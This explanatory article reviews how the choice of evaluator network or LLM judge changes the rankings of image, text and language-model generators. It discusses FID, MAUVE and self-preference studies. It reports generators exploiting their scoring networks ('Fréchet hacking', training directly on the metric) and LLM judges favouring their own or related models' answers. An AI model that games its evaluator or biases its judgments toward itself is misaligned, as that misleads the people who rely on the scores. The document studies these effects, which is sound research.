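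Perplexity is a form of likelihood, and likelihood can mislead, but tuning one language model is unlikely to produce anything as extreme as the mostly-noise mixture that Theis and colleagues described. A high correlation across settings of one generator also doesn't mean that perplexity can rank different kinds of generator.

Another measure, MAUVE, also depends on the choice of evaluator. It uses a language model to convert each text into a list of numbers, groups similar texts into clusters, and checks whether real and synthetic texts fall into those clusters equally often. When BERT did the conversion, MAUVE's correlation with downstream accuracy was 0.84 ± 0.62, a very wide uncertainty. With a large version of Sentence-T5, a model designed to represent whole sentences, the correlation was 0.93 ± 0.10. A developer who tuned with the BERT version and then reported the accuracy of a BERT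 classifier might well recreate the problem, since both steps would depend on the same pretrained model.

Kurakin and colleagues also compared three ways of fine-tuning the generator: changing all its weights, training a short prompt, and training a small set of added weights (LoRA). They report results for both BERT and the CNN, so we can check whether the ranking of the methods depends on the classifier. Across the 12 combinations of three datasets and four levels of privacy, BERT and the CNN agree on the best method every time and on the full order in ten.

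Most of these were easy decisions. For example, under the strictest privacy setting on the news data, BERT's accuracy was 89.4% with LoRA and 65.7% with full fine-tuning. Differences that large would also make it easier for a proxy such as perplexity to correlate highly, if the candidates in that test varied as much. Both disagreements occur without privacy protection, where the methods' scores are closer. On Yelp reviews, full fine-tuning scores higher than prompt training with BERT (95.9% to 93.9%) but lower with the CNN (89.3% to 91.6%). A developer's choice between those two methods would depend on which classifier guided the search.

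## Does the network that compares images change which image generator wins?

Changing the network often changes how image generators rank, including which one comes first. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, scored 23 existing generators and variants on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They used the same formula with six networks, and four different generators came first.

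### How the Fréchet distance works

The formula is the Fréchet distance, which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones:

1. Pass the real images through the chosen network and record its features, the numbers it gives for each image.
2. Do the same with the generated images, usually 50,000 of them.
3. For each set, calculate the mean of every feature and the covariance, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
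4. Treat each set as a normal distribution with that mean and covariance, and calculate the distance between the two distributions.

With r for real and g for generated, μ for the means and Σ for the covariances, the distance is

FD = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones have 6 and 1, the distance is 1² + 1² = 2. Lower is better.

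The first two steps depend on which network is chosen as the evaluator. The traditional choice is Inception-v3, which was trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. With this network, the result is called the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID).

Changing the network can change which generator wins if the networks miss different flaws, such as a misshapen hand. A difference in scale alone doesn't change the ranking. If another network gave the same feature multiplied by 3, the distance in the example would be 18 instead of 2 for the same images, but every other generator's distance would also be 9 times as large.

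### Human raters and the Inception network

The best-known evidence against Inception is in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected images from 41 generators trained on four datasets: small pictures of objects (CIFAR10), ImageNet, faces and bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants viewed real and generated images one at a time and judged whether each was real. The researchers used the 207,000 responses to calculate each generator's human error rate, the share of images that people classified wrongly. A higher rate means the images are more realistic.

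On three of the datasets, people mistook diffusion models' images for real ones significantly more often than they did GANs' images, while on faces there was no significant difference. FID still often favoured the GANs. Stein and colleagues checked whether the diffusion models scored worse because their images were less varied, and found that this didn't explain the gap.

Changing the network affected the rankings more than changing the distance formula. Two alternatives to the ordinary Fréchet distance gave essentially the same rankings when they used the same network. Stein and colleagues tried nine networks and recommend DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images. They report that it resolves the disagreement with human raters.

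The study used the settings that gave each generator its lowest FID, so all 41 had in effect been tuned using Inception. Researchers had also spent years developing GANs to lower FID. Some of the GANs' advantage may therefore exist because this selection fitted them to Inception, though the study doesn't test that.

Inception's training offers a more direct explanation. According to Stein and colleagues, *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2022) showed that Inception is insensitive to features unrelated to the ImageNet classes. FID uses features that are only one linear layer away from the network's class scores. Stein and colleagues used that paper's method to map which parts of an image affect the distance. The important regions were mostly outside the face in portraits and covered a single object in bedrooms. A portrait generator could therefore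 lower its FID by improving hats and ties but not faces.

DINOv2 isn't better on every collection of images, however. *Anomaly Score* (2023) reports a correlation with human error rates of −0.71 for FID and −0.54 for the DINOv2 distance on its own selection of generators. A good distance should have a strongly negative correlation, since people make more errors on realistic images, so FID did better here. The same paper notes that FID does poorly for generators trained on ImageNet.

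### Six networks, four winners

Yang and colleagues' more recent comparison shows how much the rankings can change with the choice of network, though it has no human ratings for most of the generators. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network like Inception, but newer. MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and SigLIP and CLIP learned to match images with captions.

To put the six distances on a common scale, Yang and colleagues divide each one by the distance that real validation images get from the same network:

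ratio = FD(generated images, training images) / FD(validation images, training images).

A ratio of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training images as unused real photographs. The overall score is the plain average of the six ratios. The table shows four of the 23 entries.

| Generator | Average | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
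| REPA-E | 3.04 | 0.70 | 1.28 | 2.44 | 2.52 | 5.04 | 6.28 |
| RAE-XL | 3.26 | 0.69 | 1.79 | 2.11 | 3.30 | 3.79 | 7.87 |
| BAR-L | 3.57 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 3.29 | 4.20 | 6.60 | 5.98 |
| Drift-L (pixel version) | 10.51 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 6.33 | 6.51 | 22.13 | 26.49 |

Of the 23 generators, BAR-L ranks first under Inception and CLIP, REPA-E under MAE, and RAE-XL under DINOv2 and SigLIP. The pixel version of Drift-L ranks first under ConvNeXt and last under CLIP.

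Across all 23 entries, Kendall's tau between the Inception and DINOv2 rankings is about 0.45, so the two networks put roughly a quarter of the pairs in opposite orders. Tau between DINOv2 and SigLIP is 0.80. Inception and ConvNeXt are both convolutional, but tau between them is only about 0.34, so a shared architecture doesn't guarantee agreement.

All four generators in the table have Inception ratios below 1, so by this measure their images are closer to the training photographs than other real photographs are. Yet people can still tell them from real images, according to Yang and colleagues. FID on ImageNet is therefore no longer much use for evaluating the best generators.

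Even with equal weights, some networks affect the total more than others, as in Du and Li's panel. For Drift-L, SigLIP and CLIP supply 77% of the total, while Inception and ConvNeXt together supply 2.5%. Drift-L's first place under ConvNeXt therefore barely affects its total. Dividing by the validation distance sets real images to 1 under every network, but the generators' ratios still spread more widely under some networks than others.

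A generator may also have been trained using one of the scoring networks. Yang and colleagues label REPA-E and RAE-XL "with semantic distillation", meaning that these generators learned partly from a pretrained network's features. If that network was DINOv2, a lead under DINOv2 is weak evidence of better images. RAE-XL's lead under SigLIP makes it less likely that such a match fully explains its results.

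### Do related networks agree?

Switching to a closely related network has a smaller effect. In *GPIC*, Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark of about 100 million images that uses DINOv2 for scoring. They applied eight variants of DINOv2 to five ImageNet generators and to real validation images. The variants came in four sizes, each with and without registers (extra inputs that reduce unusually large values in the features).

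In the three smaller sizes, registers consistently lowered the distances, mainly because they narrowed the range of feature values. The correlation between two variants' distances averaged 0.847. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which measures agreement among a group of rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 over the five generators.

Chandrasegaran and colleagues call this strong agreement, and it is good but incomplete. If there are no ties, a concordance of 0.795 among eight rankings implies an average rank correlation of (8 × 0.795 − 1)/7, or about 0.77, between pairs of rankings. Swapping two separate pairs of neighbours in a list of five gives 0.8, so two variants of the same network typically differ by about two such swaps. The figure of 0.847 also includes the real images, which are closer to the training set than any generator's images under the standard variant and could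 raise the correlation.

*The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) provides a similar test for microscopy. It compares four models in 24 settings with five feature extractors, four learned and one handcrafted, using a kernel distance that doesn't assume the features follow a normal distribution. Each extractor's average tau with the other four was between 0.39 and 0.55. Still, CELL-Diff3D came first in 22 to 24 of the settings under every learned extractor. Those extractors disagreed mainly about the other three models. TabPFGen's results on tables had the same pattern.

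### What the distance measures

A better network can't solve every problem, because the Fréchet distance compares whole collections of images and doesn't grade individual ones. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) split the distance into a sum of contributions from separate directions in feature space, where each direction is a weighted combination of features.

In a comparison of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, with photographs from the COCO dataset, one direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24.0% of FID. It ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject, and the generated images were too far towards the simple end.

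This helps to explain why giving the model more denoising steps improved its images according to ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, but made FID worse. About two thirds of the increase in FID came from the same direction, as the images moved further from COCO's cluttered scenes with more steps.

The largest direction in DINOv2's features again ran from cluttered to simple pictures and accounted for 14.0% of the distance, although this description fitted less closely. A generator that makes attractive but simple pictures would therefore score worse against COCO under both networks. That may be fair if the goal is to reproduce COCO's mix of scenes, but the score is weak evidence of whether a single picture looks good.

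For video, the choice of network has a clearer effect. Lee and Kim applied either the same distortion to every frame of real clips or a different one to each frame, which adds flicker. They identified the ten main directions associated with flicker. With motion blur, those directions accounted for 27% of the flickering clips' distance under I3D, a network trained to recognise actions, and 61% under VideoMAE-v2, which learned from unlabelled video. A generator that makes sharp but flickering video could plausibly beat one that makes steady but blurry video under I3D and lose to it under VideoMAE-v2. Lee and Kim examined only one real video generator, so they didn't test whether such a reversal happens.

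### Training on the distance itself

Yang and colleagues also trained generators directly to reduce the Fréchet distance. This should match the generators to the evaluator more closely than choosing among 50 finished settings, as in tuning with CatBoost, because every training step can improve the match.

Such training is difficult because a reliable covariance estimate needs tens of thousands of images, while a training step normally handles about 1,000. Yang and colleagues keep running averages of the means and covariances from earlier steps, and adjust the generator only through the current images. Starting from one generator, pMF-B, they trained separate versions using different networks to compare images. The table gives the ratios, where 1 again means the generated images are as close as real validation images.

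| Network used in training | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.98 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 |
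| SigLIP | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 |

Each version scores best under the network used to train it. Inception and CLIP rank the five trained versions in opposite orders (tau = −1). CLIP wasn't used in the training, but it isn't a neutral evaluator of the SigLIP version because CLIP and SigLIP both learned from captions. DINOv2 gives some independent support for CLIP's ranking, because it also ranks the SigLIP version first and the Inception version last when its own version is left out.

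Yang and colleagues judge from sample images that the Inception version doesn't look the best, despite its record-low FID. Their human study can't confirm this, because it tested only versions trained with SigLIP, Inception and MAE together. The 17 participants, who cast 2,929 votes, preferred these versions to the originals for all three types of generator, but still preferred real photographs to the best generated images.

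Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give examples in *AdvFD* of a generator exploiting its evaluator, which they call Fréchet hacking. They found a single noise pattern that lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56 when added to all of pMF-B's images, but visibly spoiled them. When they trained another generator, JiT-B, on Inception alone, its Inception ratio fell by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000, but its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%.

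Their remedy, AdvFD, keeps SigLIP, MAE and Inception as fixed training networks and adds a fourth, which starts as a copy of Inception and learns to increase the distance between real and generated images while the generator learns to reduce it. Gao and colleagues rescale the fourth network's features at each stage because it could otherwise increase the distance just by multiplying them, as in the earlier example with the factor of 3. They use ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP only for scoring.

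The averages for JiT-H, a larger relative of JiT-B, show how much of the gain carries over.

| Version of JiT-H | SigLIP, MAE and Inception | ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.25 | 9.07 |
| Trained on the three fixed networks | 0.85 | 4.44 |
| AdvFD | 0.67 | 2.93 |

Training on the fixed networks cut the average ratio by 86% when measured with those networks and by 51% when measured with the other three, so only part of the gain carried over. After this training, the generated images were closer to the training set than real validation images were when measured with the fixed networks, but more than four times as far from it as the real images when measured with the other three.

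AdvFD cut the second group's average by another 34%. The improvement was smaller for the pMF generators, at 7% for pMF-H and 6% for pMF-L. The average for pMF-B stayed at 4.49, although Gao and colleagues write that AdvFD improved every measure at every size.

ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP may not be fully held out, either. Gao and colleagues tried several weights for the changing network on JiT-B, and their main JiT results use the weight with the best score from these three networks. If they chose it for that reason, their scores influenced the tuning. That is unlikely to account for a 34% gain, but the paper has no ratings from people, which would be a more independent check.

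For their own benchmark, Chandrasegaran and colleagues strongly discourage training with DINOv2 features and require developers to disclose any such training. They also warn that DINOv2's training data may include some of the test images.

### When the images are for training a classifier

In medicine, generated images are often used to enlarge a training set, so the obvious test is whether they improve the model trained on it. *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven distance measures with this kind of test on retinal images.

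Their main task was to detect glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye. The training set had 78,537 images without referable glaucoma and only 2,616 with it, so they added 75,921 generated images of glaucoma to balance the two classes. They trained two classifiers, ResNet-50 and Swin-T, which had F1 scores of 64.57% and 63.73% when trained without the generated images. A second task was to outline layers of the retina in cross-sectional scans, with just 50 real images for training and 50 for testing.

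The 24 generators were variants of three models. Ten were successive checkpoints of a GAN, with FIDs from 194 down to 6, and the other 14 came from two diffusion models run with different numbers of steps. The seven measures used four networks: Inception, CLIP, DINOv2 and RETFound, which was trained on retinal images.

The measures mostly agreed. Wu and colleagues calculated tau for every pair of measures within each of the three models, and 62 of the 63 values were above 0.5. But they report that the measures' rankings did not match how useful the generated images were in the two tasks. Agreement between several networks is therefore weak evidence that any of them measures what the user needs. Agreement was also fairly easy to achieve here, because the variants included very poor early checkpoints that any reasonable measure should rank last.

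RETFound doesn't appear to have solved the problem. Wu and colleagues don't exempt it from their overall conclusion, and its features were no better than the other networks' on two simple statistics, sparsity and entropy. Its distance ranked the generators much as the others did, so it could not have matched the downstream results much better. Wu and colleagues also cite Woodland and colleagues (2024), who found that a network trained on radiology images agreed less with human judgements of realism than one trained on ImageNet. Choosing a network from the right medical field is sensible, but these results give no reason to trust its ranking without also training the classifier.

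## Does the choice of judge change the ranking of language models?

Yes, the choice of judge can even change which model comes first. In a recent medical comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra came first when it was the judge, while a panel of eight judges put Claude Opus 5 first by a wide margin. Most judges that researchers have tested favour answers from their own model or its relatives, but the strength of this preference varies greatly, and a few judges show no preference or the opposite one. The choice of judge matters most when the models are close in quality.

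### From verdicts to a ranking

A language-model judge receives a question, one or more answers, and instructions. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers. In direct scoring, it grades a single answer on a scale such as 1 to 5. With a rubric, it decides separately whether the answer meets each item on a list, and the score is the share of items met.

Scores and rubric results only need averaging. Pairwise verdicts can become win rates or Elo ratings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, give the basic Elo update after each comparison:

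new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is the win probability implied by the current ratings. K is a constant, here 32. If two models have equal ratings, the winner gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points. If the winner had a 90% chance of winning, it gains only 3.2 points.

When Zhang and colleagues had ten models judge the same answers, GPT-4o gave its own answers an Elo rating 38% below the other judges' average, while GLM-4-flash rated its own 90% above. Elo ratings have no natural zero, so the sizes of these percentages mean little, but if the other judges were about right, the two models erred in opposite directions.

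### A biased judge or a better writer?

If a judge picks its own answers 70% of the time, it may be biased, or its answers may be better. In the two-way decomposition used earlier for tables, the 70% combines the generator effect with the interaction, and only the interaction can contain bias.

A language model that prefers its own answers when judging may do so because those answers are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate this justified self-preference from the harmful kind. It found that better generators tend to be better judges too, so a strong model that often picks its own answers may often be right. But people mostly use model judges where no answer key exists, so researchers need another reference for quality.

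### Human ratings as the reference

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human ratings. They fit a regression to the judges' scores:

judge's score = α + δ + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + η + noise.

Here α is a constant, δ is the judge's general leniency, and β is how closely its scores follow the human ones. "Own" equals 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ is the self-bias. "Family" equals 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it, so λ is the family bias. The last constant, η, allows for differences between the qualities being rated, such as completeness and faithfulness. In their illustration, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. The judge then gives an answer that people rate at 0.5 a score of 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

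Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, and all nine also judged the answers. Three trained annotators rated every answer on six qualities. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive self-bias. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet had almost none, and Llama 3 8B had a significant negative self-bias, mainly because it marked down the faithfulness of its own answers. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

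The biases are small in absolute terms, but so are the gaps between models, because most average scores fall between 0.90 and 1.0. Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that a gap of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o is about the size of the self-bias. Either model could plausibly rank higher, depending on which of them was the judge.

The human ratings are a noisy reference, with chance-corrected agreement between annotators averaging only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. If the ratings miss part of a real difference in quality, the regression can count the missing part as self-bias, which would make strong models look more biased than they are. As a check, Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with those of language models from an unrelated family and got similar results. This makes annotator noise a less likely explanation for the measured self-bias, although language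 models may share preferences that people don't have.

### Subtracting a gold judgment

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use other language models as the reference from the start. Let δ be the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and a rival's, and b the judge's bias towards its own answer. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability, they define

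DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)].

One measure of a judge's bias toward its own answers is the win rate it gives them minus the win rate that a gold judgment gives them. The gold judgment combines verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. On 100 prompts, it gave Llama 3.1 70B a 66% win rate over Llama 3.1 8B, close to the 63% that people gave. However, it agreed with people on only 74 of the 100 individual verdicts.

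Comparing a judge's verdicts with the gold judgment can reverse the conclusion about whether it favors itself. On 500 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated itself against Llama 3.1 70B. It gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, compared with 54.5% under the gold judgment, so its DBG score is −2.2 points. Without the gold judgment, Qwen would appear to mildly favor itself, because Llama as judge gave it a win rate of only 50.0%.

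The winner also changed between DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. The DeepSeek model narrowly lost under the gold judgment, with a win rate of 49.0%, but won with 53.8% when it was the judge. With about 500 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is roughly 2.2 points, so the narrow loss could be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference. Against Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B had only 2.1. However, a model can also get a high score because it is bad at judging. A tiny model's answers usually lose to those of a model 140 times its size, but a judge that guesses at random picks its own answers 50% of the time, whatever their quality. If the gold win rate for Qwen2.5-0.5B was 8.3%, guessing would produce a DBG score of exactly 41.7 (50 − 8.3).

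Studies of self-preference often seem to mistake a judge's uncertainty for bias toward its own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and compared each judge's verdicts on pairs that included its own answer with its verdicts on pairs that didn't. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. After correction for uncertainty, 44% of the experiments should have reported no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers, and half of the reported values lost statistical significance, though some evidence of bias remained.

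### Every judge family against every candidate family

A crossed design, in which every judge family evaluates every candidate family, lets researchers compare judges without a gold judgment. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used this design with four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Four judges each compared all six pairs of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, producing 9,312 verdicts. No judge evaluated its own output, so the study measures only family preference.

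The earlier two-way decomposition also applies to each judge's average support for each candidate, where b is the candidate's quality and γ is the interaction. One natural measure of a judge's bias is its support for its own family minus its average support for the others. In this design, that difference is 4/3 × (b + γ), so a strong family's judge looks biased just because its candidate is good. Subtracting other judges' average support for the same candidate instead gives 4/3 × γ, which doesn't depend on the candidate's quality.

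| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference between judges | Difference between candidates, same judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.16 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.06 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.06 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.00 |

The last column can be calculated from the other columns because each judge's support adds up to 2. It has a correlation of 0.95 with the candidates' overall strength, and it makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi fair. The corrected differences are 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and all four are statistically significant.

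Indecision could still explain part of this. The Yi judge's support for Yi was 0.497, almost exactly what coin flips would give, so from that figure alone we can't tell whether the judge preferred its own family or failed to see that Yi's answers were weaker. The evidence of family preference is clearer for Gemma, because its own family's judge put it above 0.5 and the others put it below.

The Gemma judge also changed its choice of winner in 78.8% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. The rate across all four judges was 55.4%. Awuni and colleagues count each reversal as a tie, which removes any simple preference for the first answer but also any family preference in those pairs.

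Judges favored models from their own family, and adding human verdicts on a subset of 248 comparisons to a statistical model barely changed the coefficient for a shared family (0.370 before and 0.382 after). The preference was better explained by how predictable the judges found the answers. They gave each token (a word or piece of a word) in a related model's answer a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for unrelated models. Accounting for this difference cut the coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Predictability may not cause the preference, since good answers could also be easier to predict.

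### One answer, eight judges

The largest effects among current models come from Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. Eight models answered 620 questions that practising US doctors had asked, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model.

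A positive number means the model ranked its own answer closer to first than the others did. All the judges rank the same text, so writing well does not raise a model's number. The average ranks below follow from the published win rates and rank biases. The last column shows the same comparison using scores from 0 to 5.

| Model | Average rank, own judge | Average rank, other judges | Rank bias | Score bias |
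|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

The average rank bias is 1.22 places, and every judge's is positive. This bias is large enough to change the winner. The full panel ranks Opus first in 69.3% of judgments and Terra first in 17.5%, but Terra comes first when only its own judgments are counted. Terra gave its own answers an average rank of 1.44. Two answers can't share a place, so the ranks of any two add up to at least 3, and no rival can have averaged better than 1.56.

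Averaging over a panel of judges doesn't fully remove the distortion. Across all eight judges, Sol is fourth at 4.30 and Sonnet fifth at 4.39, but Sonnet moves ahead of Sol if we leave out each model's verdicts on its own answers.

Terra ranks its own answers far higher than the other judges do, yet its score bias is −0.75, probably because it is a strict judge. Strictness lowers scores but doesn't affect ranks, so ranks are the better measure here. A negative score bias alone is weak evidence that a judge underrates its own answers.

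Random errors could produce the small biases of the two Qwen models. Random ranks average 4.5, so guessing moves weak answers up. If Qwen 3.8 27B had placed its own answer at random about one time in eight, that would be enough to produce its bias of 0.32. Random errors don't explain the biases of the GPT models, because guessing would have moved Terra's answers down and could have moved Sol's up by at most about 0.2 places.

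Ansari and colleagues also had the models judge 200 simulated consultations between a doctor and a patient. The bias was smaller there, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, and didn't clearly depend on conversation length. Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so a model may sometimes have been right to rank its own answer higher than the other seven models did.

### When a judge's relative writes the training data

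Judges can also favour models trained on their output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The table compares two of these students, both based on Mistral 7B, on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
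|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge rates its own student highest, so the winner depends on the judge. This is the closest counterpart to tuning a table generator with CatBoost and then scoring it with CatBoost or a similar model. Here, the match between student and judge comes from the training data, and no one trained the students to score well with the judge.

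Li and colleagues' leakage score measures each student's advantage relative to its average win rate under the two judges. GPT-4o's student averages (55.1 + 36.8)/2 = 45.95%, so its win rate under its own teacher is 9.15/45.95 = 19.9% above its average. The same calculation gives 16.9% for Gemini's student, and the leakage score is the mean of the two, 18.4%. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the score is 28.7%.

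The score falls as the relation between judge and teacher becomes more distant:

| Relation between judge and teacher | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher was itself trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

The low score for older judges, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, is somewhat ambiguous. These judges are less capable, and noisy verdicts would lower the score even if their preference were as strong as that of newer judges.

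Not every pair of teachers showed the effect. When students of GPT-4o were compared with students of Llama 3.3, the average score was −0.1% for students based on Mistral and 1.7% for those based on Qwen 2.5 14B. All the large scores involved Gemini. Li and colleagues also compared the verdicts with human annotations on 100 prompts, and found that Gemini had the strongest bias towards its own students and Llama the weakest. One judge may therefore be responsible for much of the overall effect.

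The training method also matters. Students that copied the teacher's answers had an average score of 23.6%. The score was 5.2% when the teacher only chose between pairs of the student's answers, and −2.7% when the student saw a few of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt. Mixing in other training data reduced leakage roughly in proportion, with no safe threshold.

Public leaderboards provide more limited evidence. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 as its judge, while LMArena uses human votes. AlpacaEval 2.0 ranked three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT output, an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena did. Three related models are too few to support a general estimate, and the two leaderboards differ in more than their judges.

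### Do hidden names and objective rubrics help?

Hiding the models' names from the judges barely changes their bias. On the 200 questions that Ansari and colleagues tested both ways, the average rank bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown, so judges evidently don't need to see a name to favour answers from related models. In Li and colleagues' study, the GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, although a small classifier trained to do this identified the right student 82.4% of the time.

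Removing differences in style helps more. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same style, which cut the DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points. In the leakage study, removing distinctive style from the GPT and Gemini students' answers reduced the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Some bias remained in both cases, so style is probably only part of the cause.

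One might expect objective criteria to leave little room for preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with twelve models and two benchmarks where a program can check every criterion. One benchmark has instructions such as "no commas", and the other has programming problems with tests. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and calculated

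ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes.

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the instructions, eleven of the twelve judges were above 1, but only two significantly. On the programming tests, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20.15 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it rarely passed other models' failures. It was 97% accurate overall, so a ratio of 20 doesn't mean a large change in scores. GPT-5's errors could also be subtler than weaker models' errors, but its ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups of similarly difficult answers.

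Pombal and colleagues found that pairwise comparison produced considerably more self-preference than rubrics on the instructions. But adding a rubric may not help in every procedure. In the medical study, removing the five rating criteria left the rank bias at 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions.

Their results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with more subjective rubrics, better show the effect on rankings. The reference was a majority vote of five judges from different families. After adjusting for how strict each judge was overall, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, was less likely to wrongly pass its own failures than those of unrelated models, with a ratio of 0.71.

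Adding each judge's deviations to the reference scores puts GPT-5 first under eleven of the twelve judges, including those from rival families. Gemma 3 4B, the least accurate judge, ranks gpt-oss-120B first instead. It also raises its own rank from tenth to almost level with GPT-5, with the two in fourth and fifth place. Under four other judges, Qwen 3 235B overtakes gpt-oss-120B for second place, each time by less than half a point. The clear leader therefore kept its position under most judges, as TabPFGen did on tables, but the order of closely scored models below it was less stable.

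### What mixed panels can and can't remove

Combining judges from different families works better when their errors differ. On the programming tests, a majority vote by Pombal and colleagues' committee of judges from five families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's answers from 20.15 to 4.18, and for Claude Sonnet's from 1.78 to 1.29. On the instructions, no member's ratio fell significantly. The judges often marked the same failed criteria as passed, and a majority vote can't correct an error that most judges make.

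Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to adjust each judge's verdicts towards the panel's consensus. The spread of GPT-4o's ratings across judges fell from 162.0 to 71.5 Elo points, as expected, since the training rewarded agreement. The judges' average correlation with human rankings also rose from 0.65 to 0.81 on a separate set of 100 prompts, which is better evidence that the adjustment helps.

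The judges' consensus may still reflect a shared preference, such as for long answers. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with an improvement of 1.31 places across the panel. Longer answers may have been more complete, but if the judges were rewarding length itself, adding more such judges wouldn't remove the bias.

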